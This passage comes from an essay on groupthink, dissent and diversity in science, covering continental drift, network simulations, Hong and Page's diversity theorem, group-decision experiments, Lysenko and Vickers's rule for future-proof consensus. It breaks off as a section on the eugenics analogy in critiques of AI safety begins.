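In everyday use, "groupthink" often means even less. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, used the word 15 times in his evidence to Parliament about Britain's response to Covid. *Who Will Fight Group Think?*, a blog post, quotes the journalist Nicholas Wade, who cited bankers' faith in house prices and then suggested that climatologists might be wrong about global warming. To support that suggestion, he would need evidence of how climatologists treat objections, which the behaviour of bankers cannot provide. Aldag notes that some people use "groupthink" for whatever a group did before a bad outcome. That definition covers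 every group failure, so it cannot explain why any of them happened.

### From a committee to a scientific field

Janis wrote about small groups whose members knew one another, had a leader and had to make a decision under pressure. A research field may have thousands of members who never meet, and rarely has a deadline. A scientist who disagrees with her colleagues can publish without their consent if a journal will take the paper. She may become famous if she is right, while an adviser who embarrasses a president has less to gain.

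The philosopher Miriam Solomon nevertheless applied the idea of groupthink to science in a 2006 paper, "Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds". She argued that discussion often makes a group less successful because it leads to groupthink and suppresses dissent. She proposed combining people's separate judgments instead, as a market or a vote does. She had already maintained, in Solomon (2001), *Consensus in Science*, that science has often progressed without consensus. Her position challenges Longino, who makes critical discussion the basis of objectivity.

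*Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) makes the most direct objection to Solomon, arguing that scientists in a specialty do not reach consensus by deliberating. If so, research on groupthink explains little about how a whole field comes to agree. The paper accepts that groupthink threatens research teams when they have to come up with alternatives. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* also looks at small teams, and rejects both Longino's optimism and Solomon's pessimism about discussion.

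This suggests looking for groupthink in small groups within a field, such as research teams, grant panels and committees of learned societies. For example, only 15 people took part in British geneticists' 1934 vote against commenting on heredity in public. A few such groups can influence a whole field if they control its money or journals.

In 2009, Daniel Klein and Charlotta Stern proposed another way that views in an academic field could become uniform. They argued that university departments choose new members by majority vote and that a few leading departments train professors for the rest, so the leading departments' views spread through the discipline. This could happen even if nobody felt any pressure to agree. Janis's experiments and cases do not test this theory of hiring and training.

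### The American geologists as a test

American geologists' rejection of continental drift shows what happens when one applies Janis's list to a whole field. The histories by Oreskes and Newman provide this evidence on the eight symptoms:

| Symptom | American geologists |
|---|---|
| Belief that the group cannot fail | No clear evidence |
| Belief in its own morality | They associated their method with democracy and thought Wegener's was autocratic |
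| Explaining away warnings | They accepted land bridges, for which the only evidence was the fossils |
| Crude view of opponents | A few leaders would not listen to foreigners, if Newman is right |
| Self-censorship | Unknown |
| Illusion of unanimity | Unlikely, since Daly defended drift in print |
| Pressure on dissenters | Some contempt, but Daly held a chair at Harvard |
| Mindguards | Unlikely, since an American institution published du Toit's work |

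By Janis's 1989 standard, the geologists' response to continental drift was not groupthink, though a critic could call it that by considering only the three symptoms that seem to fit. Most of Janis's conditions for groupthink were also missing. The geologists had no common leader or deadline, and they argued about drift for decades. They did have similar training, and most of their research had been on the same continent.

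The groupthink label is still useful because it raises the question of whether geologists censored themselves, and the answer would help test Newman's account of a few powerful men. McCauley's distinction also applies, since geologists who were only complying could have changed sides quickly once those men had gone.

Calling the episode groupthink obscures the reasons geologists gave for rejecting drift. A geologist who trusted Pratt's version of isostasy might have rejected it even if he had worked alone. His mistake would have come from what he had learned and where he had worked, not from a wish to agree. Janis's remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, would have done little for him, because Daly and du Toit were already sincerely arguing for drift. He would have gained more from working in the Alps or South Africa. The term also implies that the geologists reasoned badly, whereas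 Weber and Šešelja argue that they were right not to accept drift yet.

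## What models and experiments show about dissent and diversity

Researchers can't rerun the history of American geology with freer criticism or a more varied membership, so to isolate the effects of dissent and diversity they use simpler settings where they can change one thing at a time. Philosophers simulate communities on computers, psychologists give problems to small groups, and economists compare scientific fields before and after a sudden change. "Diversity" means something different in almost every study. It can be a range of opinions, a variety of approaches to a problem, or a mix of men and women, and a result about one kind may not hold for another.

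### When sharing results spreads a mistake

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simulation to argue that too much communication among researchers was to blame in the ulcer case. The simulated researchers are like doctors who know how well an old drug works but are unsure whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a hunch and gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then uses Bayes' theorem to revise her belief based on her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. A doctor who gives up on the new drug stops producing evidence about it, so if the new drug is better but all the doctors give up on it, they will never find out.

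Suppose a new drug works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Three teams each plan to try the new drug on ten patients, and will drop it if it cures fewer than half. Each team has about a 17% chance of seeing four cures or fewer. If one team goes first and the other two accept its result without running their own trials, the community has that same 17% chance of losing the better drug. If all three run their trials and pool the 30 results, the chance is about 10%. If each team relies only on its own results, all three drop the better drug only about 0.5% of the time, and any team that keeps using it can later persuade the others to return to it. However, working separately also creates a 42% chance that at least one team drops the better drug for a while.

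In Zollman's simulations, doctors in a ring who each heard from only two neighbours settled on the better drug more often than doctors who all heard from one another, but they took longer.

The advantage is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that Zollman's new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. That is one extra cure per 1,000 patients, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. When they reran the simulation with ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank with more doctors. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was always right but needed 1,977 rounds.

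So the effect occurs only when there are few researchers, little data and rival theories that are hard to tell apart. The example of the three teams shows how it works, but isn't evidence that real communities often suffer from it. Rosenstock and her colleagues also think there are better remedies than withholding results from scientists, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular theory, or having everyone demand more data before giving it up. If the three teams had agreed to pool 300 results before deciding, their chance of dropping the better drug would have been about 0.02%.

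*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) showed that stubborn scientists, those with extreme initial beliefs, can keep a community considering both options, much as limited communication does. But a community with both features may never agree. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) argues more generally that anything that keeps a community from settling too early can also keep it from settling on a theory that works. In a variant by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, where some participants only want to sway the others, as the tobacco companies did, well-connected communities do better.

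In these models, diversity is a temporary spread of opinion among people who could otherwise be identical. The models support Solomon's view that somebody should have been working on continental drift in the 1930s, but they don't support hiding results from geologists or distrusting every field that agrees quickly.

A community can also go wrong because its members share their conclusions but not their evidence. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of this research, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. If the first three people say red and you then draw two blues and a red, you will say red too. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so her marbles and yours together include at least as many reds as blues, and the second announcement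 adds a little more evidence for red. Everyone after you also says red, whatever they draw. The group can therefore be wrong even though everyone reasoned well and nobody pressured anyone.

Groups in laboratory versions do waste information in roughly this way. Some people stubbornly trust the marble they drew, which helps those who come after them. The mistake would be much less likely if people announced what they had drawn, which is one reason to prefer published data to statements of opinion.

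### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known formal case for varied groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They focused on differences in how people represent a problem and search for an answer. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, says they did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age.

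In their simulation, 2,000 possible answers are arranged in a circle, and each has a random score for how good it is. Each problem solver has three different step lengths. A solver with steps of 4, 12 and 5 checks the answer four places ahead and moves there if it is better, then does the same with 12 places and then five, and repeats this until none of the three steps leads to a better answer. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and they take turns until nobody can improve the answer.

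Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with heights from 1 to 100 and steps of up to 12, which allows 1,320 different solvers. The nine solvers that did best alone reached an average height of 92.53 as a group, while nine picked at random reached 94.82. The random group's lead was small, but it won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers lost because they were too alike. On one set of heights, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, so they kept checking the same places and getting stuck at the same points.

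Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and Page later wrote that it was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that one solver is better than all the others, and that whenever any solver gets stuck, another can improve on the result.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), which explains the proof with six solvers and a die. If the die is rolled 50 times and a copy of the solver whose number comes up is added to a group each time, the group will almost certainly include all six, who between them always find the best answer. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 solvers are kept, they will be 50 copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck in the same place and do no better than one. The random group wins, but only because the assumptions guarantee it. As Thompson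 says, an employer choosing among real applicants cannot hire 50 clones of one of them.

She also found a mistake in the theorem. If two answers are equally good, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back, so they keep moving without making progress. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but its conclusion still follows almost directly from its assumptions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also describes the theorem as trivial, and derives a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity.

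Thompson's remaining objection was that the random groups won because they were random. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. But that measure treats a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both can look in the same places. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer defends diversity as the explanation and proposes measuring it by how many of the available steps a group's members cover between them. Grim and his colleagues report that some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values what she says about randomness. Singer has the better argument about randomness, but Thompson has the better one about the theorem,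 so the case for diversity has to rest on the simulation.

The simulation has a problem that Thompson did not stress. Its heights are random, so the solver who does best on one set will probably not stand out on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore think "luckiest" would be a better word than "best". They expect an expert to do well on new problems of the same kind. When they gave neighbouring answers similar heights, success carried over from one problem to the next, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated Hong and Page's models, but reached the more pessimistic conclusion that the models cannot show when diversity beats ability.

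Few studies have tested Hong and Page's prediction on people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same people faced an abstract statistical problem. The marble result is only loosely related to the model, because averaging guesses can cancel out their errors, whereas the model's solvers build on one another's work.

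The model also concerns a search among thousands of options, but many scientific disputes have only two sides. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* cites a proof that models of this kind do not apply to yes-or-no questions. When Duijf tried such a model with ten options, diverse and expert groups did equally well. The model's result therefore has little bearing on whether geologists should have believed in continental drift. It may be more relevant to how they looked for a mechanism, because there were many possibilities and nobody knew which would work.

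People have still cited Hong and Page for much broader conclusions, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces. Applying a result about step lengths to race or sex requires evidence that people from different groups approach the problem in question differently. Jacobi's example fits that assumption, but the example of women in the eugenics movement does not.

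### What groups do with disagreement

Discussion can help a great deal when someone in the group can show the others the answer. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that 10–20% of people solve alone but about 70% of groups solve. Groups find it harder to reach the answer when each member holds only a piece of it.

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate's profile was clearly the best, and when every student read all the information, 83% of groups chose him. In other groups, everyone read about his faults, but the researchers divided his good points among the members, so that most of them began by preferring a rival. The members could still have learned all his good points by talking to each other, but only 24% of these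 groups chose him.

Later experiments found that groups spend much of their discussion on facts that everyone already has. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew everything. The experimenters had arranged the information to mislead people, so real committees probably do better. Still, the experiments show that diversity in what members know doesn't ensure that the group uses that knowledge. A newcomer who knows something the others don't may never mention it, or may mention it once before the group moves on.

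Open disagreement makes groups examine a problem more thoroughly. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even if all three were wrong, because they discussed the case more intensively and with less bias. Groups did better still if one member had favoured the right candidate from the start.

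This is a stronger argument for tolerating dissenters than the hope that they will turn out to be right. It has limits, though, because these groups met only once and everyone in them wanted the right answer. Neither was true of the tobacco companies' long campaign.

Janis and others recommended appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with authentic dissent. Groups came up with more solutions when a dissenting member seemed to believe what she said than when they knew she was playing an assigned role. A related study by Nemeth's group suggested that a devil's advocate may even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold. In 2002 Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that an appointed critic did less than real disagreement to stop groups from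 favouring information that supported their first choice.

An organisation can get sincere disagreement only by admitting people who disagree and letting them stay, which takes longer than appointing a critic. These experiments, like those on groupthink, involved small groups, and they measured ideas and searches for information more often than whether the final decision was right.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

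Field studies are less controlled but cover real science over many years. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' small fields with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published about 9% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

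There is only weak evidence that the stars had kept outsiders out by rejecting their rivals' papers and grant applications, because few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died. The economists think that outsiders had mostly been unwilling to challenge a leader in her own field. They also found that fewer outsiders entered a field after a star's death if the star's collaborators still held such positions or if the field was close-knit.

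This makes Newman's account of American geology, in which a few powerful men shut out continental drift, somewhat more plausible. It also suggests that these men did not need to do much if others avoided the idea on their own. Closed criticism of that kind would leave no rejected manuscripts for a historian to find.

But the study does not show that the stars were wrong. A paper may be highly cited because it is fashionable, and a field may change direction without correcting an error. The 9% increase is also modest. The newcomers differed from the insiders in what they had read and whom they had worked with, so the result is not direct evidence about diversity of sex or ethnicity.

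### Who studies a problem, and whose ideas others use

Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021) used software to classify the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. The difference persisted over decades and within areas of research, so women's entry into specialties that deal with women's bodies does not fully explain it. The researchers estimate that thousands of inventions for women were never made because so few inventors were women.

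This study is the best available test of the idea that a medical profession with more women would have collected Jacobi's kind of evidence sooner, and its result supports that idea. But the figure is relative. If 10% of men's patents concerned women's health, 13.5% of women's would, so most female inventors would still work on other things, and men would have made many of the inventions that help women. The study is also about which problems people choose. It does not show that women judge evidence better, or that the doctors who believed Clarke would have listened to their female colleagues had they had more of them.

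Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020) analysed the dissertations of nearly everyone who received a US doctorate from 1977 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They treated a dissertation as novel if it was the first to link two concepts, and counted how often later dissertations used the same link. Women and members of under-represented racial groups introduced more new links on average, but other scholars adopted those links less often. Even when their links were adopted, they were less likely to go on to an academic career than members of the majority who had made the same contribution.

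Part of the explanation is that these students tended to connect more distant ideas, and other scholars are slower to adopt such links whoever proposes them. A new link may also be a bad idea, which the software cannot detect. Adoption is also narrower than uptake in Longino's sense, which includes reasoned rejection. With those reservations, the pattern is what worried Longino when she asked for equality of intellectual authority. It also fits what happened to Jacobi after she won Harvard's prize.

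## What a set of chosen failures can prove

The models and experiments suggest that dissent and varied membership often help a group, but they don't show how often a real science goes wrong without them. The historical episodes can't show this on their own either, because people chose them knowing the scientists had been wrong.

### The episodes side by side

The last column below gives the result of the causal test for each episode. The test has three links, which are that the community was closed or narrow, that this kept out specific criticism or evidence, and that the exclusion delayed the correction. Cold War planning has two rows because the missile gap and the omission of fire had different causes.

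| Episode | Who was missing | Criticism at the time | Uptake | What corrected the error | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-energy theory | Women | Replies from 1874, Jacobi's data in 1877 | Little, since many doctors still held the belief in 1900 | Surveys and tests of women, over decades | Narrow membership probably delayed the evidence; unclear whether it prolonged the belief |
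| Continental drift | Geologists who had worked on other continents | Daly, Holmes and du Toit, in print | Replies, including the land bridges | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor | Narrow training made the evidence look weak; some delay likely, but the surveys needed military money |
| Eugenics | The people it targeted | In print from 1913, but often private | A few scientists recanted | Medical and genetic studies, revulsion at Nazi crimes | Private doubts misled the public; the laws might have passed anyway |
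| Social psychology | Perhaps conservatives | In print from 1959 | Citations, but little change for 50 years | Large replications, new places to publish | Unanswered criticism probably delayed reform |
| Missile gap | No obvious group | Dissenting footnotes, doubts about missing construction | Little before 1961 | Satellite photographs | Fails, because Soviet secrecy hid the data |
| Fire damage | Scientists without security clearances | Brodie in 1952, Burke and Kistiakowsky in 1960 | Planners rejected it in 1961 | Nothing by the early 1990s | Secrecy kept critics out, but critics inside failed too |

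Most of these communities were closed or narrow in some way, but it is much harder to show that this delayed the correction of their errors. The best evidence of delay comes from social psychology, because medical journals had a similar problem and acted years earlier. In *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, Ball (2015) disputes the general claim by several popular science authors that bad ideas held back good ones.

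Continental drift allows a rough check. In the Preposterous Universe interview *Naomi Oreskes on Climate Change and the Distortion of Scientific Facts*, Oreskes recalled that people in England saw plate tectonics more as a continuation of the old debate about drift than as a revolution. British groups also did much of the early magnetic work. Keeping the question open may have helped them find the evidence, but Britain did not arrive at plate tectonics decades before the United States.

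The decisive work on plate tectonics also came from more people than the few who became famous. In *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, published in Physics Today, Oreskes credits more than two dozen scientists, including Marie Tharp and Tanya Atwater. The inclusion of these two women is not enough to show that a more varied membership made the difference.

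### Six candidate warning signs

The episodes suggest six things that an observer could look for:

1. The community excludes relevant people, as medicine excluded women.
2. Objections go unanswered, as Cohen's and Meehl's mostly did.
3. A standard of method rules out evidence, as when American geologists distrusted Wegener's way of arguing.
4. The work is secret or depends on a single patron, as nuclear war planning did.
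5. Nobody tests the view against outcomes. Clarke never compared girls who studied with girls who did not.
6. Policy runs ahead of agreement, as sterilisation laws did.

A warning sign has to be more common when an agreed view is wrong than when it is right. These episodes include only views that were wrong, so they can't show whether closed criticism and narrow membership are more common in such cases.

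### The selection problem

According to The Daily Princetonian, Oreskes told a Princeton audience that the novelist Michael Crichton had argued that the consensus on climate change should be rejected, just as the consensus for eugenics should have been. She answered that scientists had disputed eugenics. But even if every geneticist had supported it, Crichton would have needed to know how often scientists agree and are right to draw that conclusion. Clarke had made a similar mistake by looking only at sick patients.

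Suppose scientists agree on 1,000 views, of which 100 are wrong, and a warning sign appears in 90 of the wrong ones. If the sign also appears in 540 of the 900 correct views (60%), then 90 of the 630 views that show it are wrong, or 14%. Since 10% of all the views are wrong, someone who notices the sign should be only slightly more suspicious than before. If the sign appears in just 90 of the correct views (10%), half of the views that show it are wrong. A historian can't find out which case applies by studying more failures, because the two cases differ only in how often the sign appears in correct views.

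Counting several signs helps less than one might hope, because signs tend to occur together. Secrecy, for example, also excludes people and prevents objections. Suppose 10% of views are wrong, and six signs each appear in 90% of wrong views and 60% of correct ones. If the signs occurred independently, a view that showed all six would have a 56% chance of being wrong. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 14%, the same as for a view known to show only one.

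Even the figure of 90% is a guess. If five failures were drawn at random from all scientific failures and all five showed a sign, the sign might still appear in only 55% of failures. At that rate, five random failures would all show it about one time in twenty.

### How often agreed views are wrong

The calculations also depend on how many agreed views are wrong. *How Common Are Science Failures?*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes a rough estimate. He counted only errors since 1900 in a theory central to a whole field, where scientists had resisted a well-known correct alternative and everyone now agrees they were wrong. He could think of three: Freudian psychoanalysis, behaviourism in psychology, and the Soviet rejection of genetics. He supposed there were about 50 important fields with five central theories each, which gave 3 failures in 250, or 1.2%. He raised this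 to 3.6% to allow for errors that nobody has recognised yet.

The figure of 250 is little more than a guess, and a reader pointed out that two of the three failures came from a field Alexander knew well. Specialists in other subjects might add more failures. The American rejection of continental drift might qualify, although Alexander wanted cases where most supporters of the correct theory were outside the scientific establishment, and Daly, who supported drift, was at Harvard. A fairer count would take theories at random from old textbooks and record how many of them scientists later abandoned.

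If the sign appears in 90% of wrong views, these are the chances that a view showing it is wrong:

| Share of all agreed views that are wrong | Sign in 60% of correct views | Sign in 10% of correct views |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 1.2% | 2% | 10% |

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether to believe current theories. Pessimists cite a "graveyard" of widely accepted theories that turned out to be wrong in important ways. *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* gives geocentric astronomy, the caloric theory of heat and the miasma theory of disease as examples. Optimists reply that the success of modern science would be a miracle if its theories were false. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender consider the charge that both arguments neglect the base rate, the share of all theories that are true. They think this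 neglect explains why neither side can win.

### A closed group that was right

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs worked in secret for a single patron, the US government. Most were men with similar training, and outsiders could not criticise work they did not know about. They were still right that a plutonium bomb would explode, as the Trinity test showed in July 1945.

Criticism was much freer inside the Los Alamos laboratory. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists could discuss one another's problems, although the Army preferred to keep the groups apart. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest design, which fired one piece of metal into another. The laboratory dropped that design for plutonium and reorganised around a harder one. An outside observer would have seen the secrecy and the single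 patron but not the arguments among the scientists.

The physicists could also test their predictions, unlike the officers who planned nuclear attacks. In 1954 bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo device to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of its lithium would contribute almost nothing. They made this mistake while working in secret, but the test exposed it at once. Of the six signs, the lack of a test against outcomes is probably the most useful, though correct theories about unrepeatable events can lack one too.

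Some of the other signs are too common in good science to be strong evidence on their own. Nearly every scientific community before 1900 excluded women, including the communities that established the conservation of energy and the germ theory of disease. Exclusion is therefore of little use in telling that period's true views from its false ones, although it may still matter for claims about women. Governments also sometimes act on a claim before scientists agree on it, and the claim turns out to be right. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, years before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

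### Rejected claims that were wrong

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays and detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of French scientists reported seeing the effect, while many physicists elsewhere could not see it. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. The observers went on reporting the same measurements. Most physicists then lost interest.

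In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin and his colleagues described a thick form of water, later called polywater, that appeared in very narrow tubes. Other chemists suspected contamination and found impurities in the samples, and Deryagin withdrew the claim in 1973.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. A group funded by Google looked again and reported in 2019 that it found no evidence of the effect.

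A supporter of cold fusion could blame its rejection on closed criticism and point to several of the warning signs. Chemists were making claims about physics, physicists used their own standards to dismiss the heat measurements, and journals became reluctant to print new papers on the subject. However, none of the chemists was much of an outsider, since all were established scientists before they made their claims. Many critics of cold fusion had also tried the experiment, which is an important difference from psychology before 2010.

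Alexander's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checks the first ten names on a popular list of mavericks whom science supposedly ridiculed and later vindicated. He gave two of them full credit and another two half credit, so about a third of the ten held up. Many of the others had influential supporters from the start or won acceptance within a few years.

One of his two clear cases is the American geologist J Harlen Bretz, who argued that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. His colleagues resisted the idea for decades because they believed that geological change had to be gradual. They had also relied on this principle in resisting continental drift. The case against the principle as a standard of method is slightly stronger because it contributed to two errors in the same community.

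### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

Soviet biology provides a comparison that the other episodes lack. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their growing conditions. Alexander recounts that the Soviet government promoted him because he promised better harvests during a famine and because heredity seemed to limit how far communism could change people. Hermann Muller, who later signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, was working in Moscow when he publicly argued against Lysenko in 1936, and he left the following year. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the state declared genetics "a bourgeois pseudoscience", and geneticists lost their jobs.

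All three links hold in Lysenko's case. The state shut out criticism, it kept out evidence that Soviet geneticists already had, and geneticists abroad, who had the same evidence, did not make the error. They worked out the structure of DNA while Soviet universities were teaching Lysenko's theory. Soviet genetics recovered only in the mid-1960s, after Lysenko lost his political protection.

But the case is extreme, because Soviet geneticists agreed with Lysenko only once the state left them little choice. It shows how state coercion can damage a science, but offers little evidence about editors who prefer positive results or professors who keep their doubts to themselves. Alexander himself doubts that Stalin's Russia is a fair test for science today.

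The Lysenko case also shows that criticism can be closed while membership widens. Lysenko came from a peasant family, and Soviet newspapers celebrated him for it. The government silenced critics while it brought in people whom universities had long excluded, and the wider membership did not prevent the error.

### Seeing the signs in time

Oreskes believes that red flags were visible at the time in her cases, but they are easier to find once you know how the story ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events with several possible outcomes. People he told that a particular outcome had happened thought it had been more likely than did people who weren't told an outcome.

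In her interview with Rosenberg, Oreskes described a related difficulty by borrowing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's comparison of a scientific revolution to a bend in a road. Once people have gone round the bend, they can no longer see the road behind them, and they wonder how anyone intelligent could have believed the old theory. The historian's job is to retrace the steps that made it reasonable.

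An outsider looking for red flags in 1926 would have found some in Wegener's work. He thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, and the forces he proposed were far too weak. His best evidence was scattered across several specialties. The outsider might have noticed that Americans had not worked in South Africa, but would have had little reason to think this more important than Jeffreys's physics.

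Even the length of a delay depends on when one starts counting. Alexander dates the replication crisis from Ioannidis's 2005 paper and is impressed that opinion shifted in about ten years. He cites a *Nature* poll in which 90% of scientists said there was a crisis, though many called it slight. Counting from Sterling's 1959 paper makes the delay half a century.

Non-experts also have to decide whose objections to take seriously. Oreskes says they can look at social markers such as where a person works, and that it should be easy to tell a research university from a think tank with a political agenda. Ossar replies that journalists often fail to tell them apart, and that fraudulent online colleges fool many people. He also notes that scientists award one another the posts and prizes used as markers, so these are little help to a layperson who doubts the whole community. In the case of cold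 fusion, the markers would have helped only if people had looked past Fleischmann's reputation in chemistry.

Oreskes suggests that people who can't tell whether a consensus is sound compare the harm of accepting it if it is wrong with the harm of rejecting it if it is right. The comparison may help them decide what to do, but it doesn't make the consensus more likely to be true.

### Vickers's rule for a safe consensus

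The philosopher Peter Vickers approaches the problem from the other side and asks when a consensus is safe to rely on. He sets out his answer in *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, and Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, its first chapter, summarises it. A claim will last if it meets two conditions:

1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and call it an established scientific fact.
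2. The community is large and international, and includes a substantial diversity of perspectives.

Vickers says that scientists have never overturned a claim that met both conditions. He means narrow claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, which would survive even if scientists changed their minds about how smoking causes it. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, an article for general readers, he points to cases where scientists later used new instruments to check a strong consensus. They can now measure the movement of continents by satellite, and they have confirmed the benzene molecule's ring shape with microscopes.

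None of the failures in the table would have met Vickers's conditions. Swiss and Dutch geologists accepted continental drift while Americans rejected it, scientists disputed eugenics in print, and the missile estimate of August 1960 had 36 dissenting footnotes. But drift would not have met them in 1930 either. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so when a claim fails them, a reader learns nothing about whether it is true.

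Nineteenth-century physics is the hardest case for Vickers. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the important laws were so firmly established that they were very unlikely ever to be replaced. Relativity and quantum mechanics replaced them shortly afterward. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three reviewers, Vickers answers that the physicists of the time were not diverse enough to count, since at least 99% were men and they came from a few Western countries. He adds that he may set the standard as high as he likes, because he never claimed that every fact would meet it.

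This is logically correct, but it weakens his evidence. If he can exclude a community after learning that it was wrong, a perfect record is less impressive. He also suggests that a more diverse community would have been more cautious, and cites research on overconfidence in men. One of the studies is about people trading shares, so its relevance to physicists is doubtful.

All three reviewers worried about the diversity condition. Nicola Mößner asked when exactly a community meets it. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspected that it is circular, because people judge how much diversity is enough by looking at claims that have lasted. Vickers replies that nobody needs to measure the diversity of geologists to know that continents move, so such cases can show independently how much diversity is enough. David Harker imagined a more diverse community that still agreed that continents do not drift,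 and Vickers answers that history contains no such case.

Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, asks why the rule should keep working. Scientists might reach 95% agreement by adopting a view because others hold it, in which case the past record would be weaker evidence about the future. Vickers lists only 30 examples from that record, and even if they were a random sample, 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. He claims there are many more, but nobody has counted them.

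Alai looks for a firmer basis in risky predictions. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position to within one degree, which a guess would achieve about once in 180 tries. He concludes that the theory had a 1 in 180 chance of being false. This neglects the base rate. If only one candidate theory in 1,000 were true, five or six of the 999 false ones would pass the same test by luck, so a theory that passed would have about a 15% chance of being true. Alai reasonably replies that scientists don't pick theories at random, but this amounts to saying that the base rate is higher. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, discusses Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's attempt to meet this objection with a fuller version of the argument.

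The 95% figure also gives every scientist's agreement equal weight. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that the more scientists share data, methods and collaborators, the less their agreement adds to the evidence. Suppose three laboratories each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers seem equally likely at first. If all three agree after independent experiments, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1. If they agree after analysing the same data in the same way, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one laboratory.

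Finding out whether 95% agree is also difficult. Vickers suggests checking whether experts still debate a claim at their conferences, and he wants an institute that would survey scientists regularly. The conference test would have worked badly for eugenics, because several leading geneticists kept their doubts private. An anonymous survey would have worked better, since Morgan and Jennings might have disclosed in one the doubts they shared only with colleagues.

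## The eugenics analogy in critiques of AI safety

In arguing against climate science, Crichton cited eugenics only as an example of scientists agreeing on something false. The best-known critics of AI safety make the stronger claim that the effort to build and control advanced AI grew out of eugenics.

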